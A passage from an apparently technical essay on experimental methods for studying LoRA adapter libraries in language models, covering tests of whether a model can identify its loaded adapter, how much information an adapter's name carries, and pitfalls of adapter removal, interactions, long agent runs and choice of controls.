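To test whether a model can detect which adapter is loaded, researchers should swap adapters without telling the model and independently of the query's subject. In sham runs, the software unloads an adapter and then reloads it. If the model can detect its adapter, and isn't relying on causal bypass (where a swap changes the model's answer without the model detecting the adapter), the adapter it names should change after real swaps but not after sham ones.

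Comparing the model with an observer who sees only the text matters most when the model has written an answer before naming its adapter. Suppose there are ten adapters, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. The model names the right adapter in 70% of runs, and an observer who reads the same conversation names it in 65%. Nearly all of the model's success could come from reading its own answer, and only the remaining five percentage points would need another explanation.

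A weak observer would make the model look better than it is. Ferrara acknowledges that the observer in that study was the weakest kind considered. In a test with adapters, a fair observer would first see plenty of sample answers from each adapter.

Ferrara's framework also has a version where the model completes a task and the software deletes the task and the answer before prompting the model about the change. This would work well for adapters. If accuracy fell from 70% to 10% once the text was gone, the model had been relying on its answer. If accuracy stayed at 70% with the adapter still loaded, the model would seem to be detecting the adapter. Tang and colleagues have run the equivalent of a silent swap on single neurons, and Ferrara on larger parts of the network, but it still needs to be tried with whole adapters.

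### Does the name help people predict the system?

In the last part of the test, people see new queries and predict what the system will do, such as whether it will advise against signing. Some see only the query, and others also see the adapter's name. If accuracy is 70% without the name and 71.5% with it, the normalised simulatability gain is 1.5/30, or 5%. A third group should see a plausible name chosen at random, in case any label makes people think harder. The researchers should also record how confident people are, since Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident after reading explanations but hardly more accurate.

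The new queries should not mostly test outside knowledge, as Mayne and colleagues warn. In an example they cite, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea and concludes that the hummingbird is heavier. The observer must then predict whether the model will output that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. An observer who fully understood the reasoning could still get this wrong by not knowing what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

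There is also a limit to how much a name can convey. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question with even odds. If the system uses 30 adapters equally often, the name of one carries

log₂(30) ≈ 4.9 bits

An adapter's name can carry at most about 4.9 bits in a library of 30. If half of all requests went to one adapter and the rest were spread evenly over the other 29, the average would be about 3.4 bits. A LEDGAR label, which is one of 100 numbers, can carry up to 6.6 bits, so nobody could work out from the adapter's name alone which label the system gave.

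People usually see the query as well, so the experiment should measure how much information the name adds to it. If the selector is a fixed function of the query and the observer knows the function, the name adds none. If the observer instead gives one adapter a probability of 95% and divides the rest equally among the other 29, and these probabilities are accurate, the name adds about half a bit on average.

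The adapter's name is most informative when the observer didn't expect it. If an observer thought there was a 1% chance that a medical question would go to the finance adapter, learning that it did would provide 6.6 bits of information. An experiment should therefore include misrouted queries and report their results separately. Otherwise, a tiny average gain could hide the cases in which knowing the name is most useful.

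The bit count leaves out whatever an engineer can look up with the name, such as the adapter's training data.

Nobody seems to have measured the gain from an adapter's name alone. Testing this would take less work than testing the gain from explanations, because the researchers would not have to generate explanations.

### What removing an adapter can miss

Removing part of a model shows what happens without it, which is not always the same as what it was doing. When a hospital loses mains power, a generator keeps the lights on, but the mains had been powering them before. Ferrara notes a similar effect in language models, called the Hydra effect, in which other parts of the network compensate for a missing one. In the legal example, the adapter may have produced the advice not to sign, even though the base model would have reached the same advice in another way. The experiment shows that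 the advice didn't depend on the adapter, but not how the system produced it on a given occasion.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, provide evidence of such redundancy within adapters. They split what a LoRA adapter adds to a model's activations into a constant part, which is the same for every input, and a part that varies with the input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, the constant part alone kept 85% of the adapter's gain in accuracy. Removing the constant part left 61%, 84% or 75% of the gain, depending on how the researchers removed it, rather than only the other 15%. Each part could therefore produce much of the gain without the other.

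The timing of a swap also matters. Gröger and colleagues found that adapters kept 83% of their gain when they were active only while the model read the input, but 12% when they were active only while it wrote its answer. Suppose researchers let a model read a contract with the legal adapter active, then remove the adapter just before the model answers. If the software keeps the stored results from the reading, the adapter may still have most of its effect, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that it does very little. In a system that reuses stored results, researchers who rely on a log of which adapter was active during the answer could also identify the less important one. WeAct avoids this problem because it recomputes the history after each switch.

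### Adapters that work together

Removal gets harder to interpret when parts depend on each other. Suppose a system answers 10% of research questions correctly with no adapters, 10% with only a search adapter, 10% with only a writing adapter, and 60% with both. Removing either one costs 50 points, so the two losses add up to 100 points, although the adapters together gained only 50. Researchers can measure this directly by running all four conditions:

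interaction = P(both) − P(search only) − P(writing only) + P(neither)

Here the interaction is 60 − 10 − 10 + 10, or 50 points. The whole gain depends on having both adapters, so it is meaningless to ask which one caused it. Testing every combination is practical for two or three adapters, but 30 adapters have more than a billion combinations.

Parts of a single adapter can also interact. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* removed either an adapter's attention components or its MLP components (those in the layers that process each token separately). Without the attention components, the model did worse than with the full adapter but better than the base model. Without the MLP components, it did worse than the base model on one of three tasks. So the attention components seem to help as part of the full adapter but can do harm on their own.

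### Long runs

An agent may switch adapters many times during a task. Frauen and colleagues describe this kind of run as a series of decisions, each of which affects the information available for the next. If researchers swap the adapter at step 3 of 40, the model may search for something else at step 4 and find different pages, and by step 40 the run may have little in common with the original.

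Researchers can let each run continue naturally after the swap, which measures the swap's total effect. Or they can keep the recorded history fixed and swap the adapter for one step only, which measures its immediate effect. An early planning adapter might have a small immediate effect and a very large total one. If researchers write only "we removed the adapter", readers can't tell which effect they measured.

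In WeAct, swapping an adapter can also change how long the active adapter stays in control, because that adapter issues its own release command. An accurate replay has to shorten the history as WeAct does, keeping only the latest five user and tool messages in full and replacing the contents of older tool results with placeholders. Live web searches may return different results on another day, so researchers would need to save the original results. They would still have no saved results for a new search that the swapped-in adapter makes.

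Random differences also build up over a long run, so two runs with the same adapters can end differently. Researchers need many runs with and without a swap before they can attribute a difference to it. Ge's experiment had only one attempt per task, so it could not show why a particular run failed.

### Choosing a fair control

A control adapter of "equal size" could match either the one adapter that is active at a time or the whole library. Shi and colleagues compared a library of three rank-32 adapters with a single shared adapter. They tested the shared adapter at rank 32, to match the active adapter, and at rank 96, to match the whole library, because a difference in size could otherwise have explained the results.

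Two adapters with the same number of weights can also disturb a model by very different amounts. *Frames2LoRA* (2026), which generates adapters from videos, measured the size of the adapter's correction at each layer and then removed the corrections one layer at a time. Some early layers had large corrections that made little difference to the score, while later layers with similar or smaller corrections sometimes mattered more. A control that matches the legal adapter in size might therefore have a much weaker effect. A better control would change the model's predictions on unrelated text by about as much as the legal adapter does. Ferrara had trouble matching random changes by their impact, which suggests that this is hard.

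The control also determines what the experiment can show. An adapter with random weights tests whether any disturbance of that size would produce the behaviour. Even if the legal adapter has a stronger effect than this control, training on any subject might have produced that effect. An adapter trained on medical questions tests whether legal training in particular matters. To find out what the legal adapter learned, researchers could train another on the same clauses with the numbers shuffled. If that control also answers every question with a number, but usually the wrong one, then the legal adapter answers in numbers because of the format of its training data and picks the right number because its labels were correct.
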